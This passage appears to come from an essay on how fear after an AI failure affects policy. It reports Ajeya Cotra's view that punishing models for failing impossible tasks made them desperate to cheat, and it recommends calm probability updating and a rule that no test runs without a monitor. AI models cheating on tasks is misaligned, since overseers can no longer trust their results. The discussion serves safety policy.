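A scare can also lead people to choose the wrong precaution. Cotra said that when she discusses the attack with people in Washington, some ask why companies don't just punish the model. She considers this very dangerous, because punishing models for failing at impossible tasks was a large part of why they were so desperate to cheat. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, worried that more panic would lead to worse decisions in a crisis. Cotra agreed that it sometimes would, but still wanted people to find out now, while there is more time to develop remedies.

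Experts can keep alarm out of their estimates by writing down a probability before the failure and a likelihood ratio after it, then calculating the new probability from the two. They can use the alarm as motivation to take precautions that the old probability already justified. Timing matters because alarm fades. Companies that held extra cash after a nearby hurricane had given it all up within two years. A rule that no test may run without a monitor doesn't depend on people staying frightened, but they are most likely to adopt it while they are.
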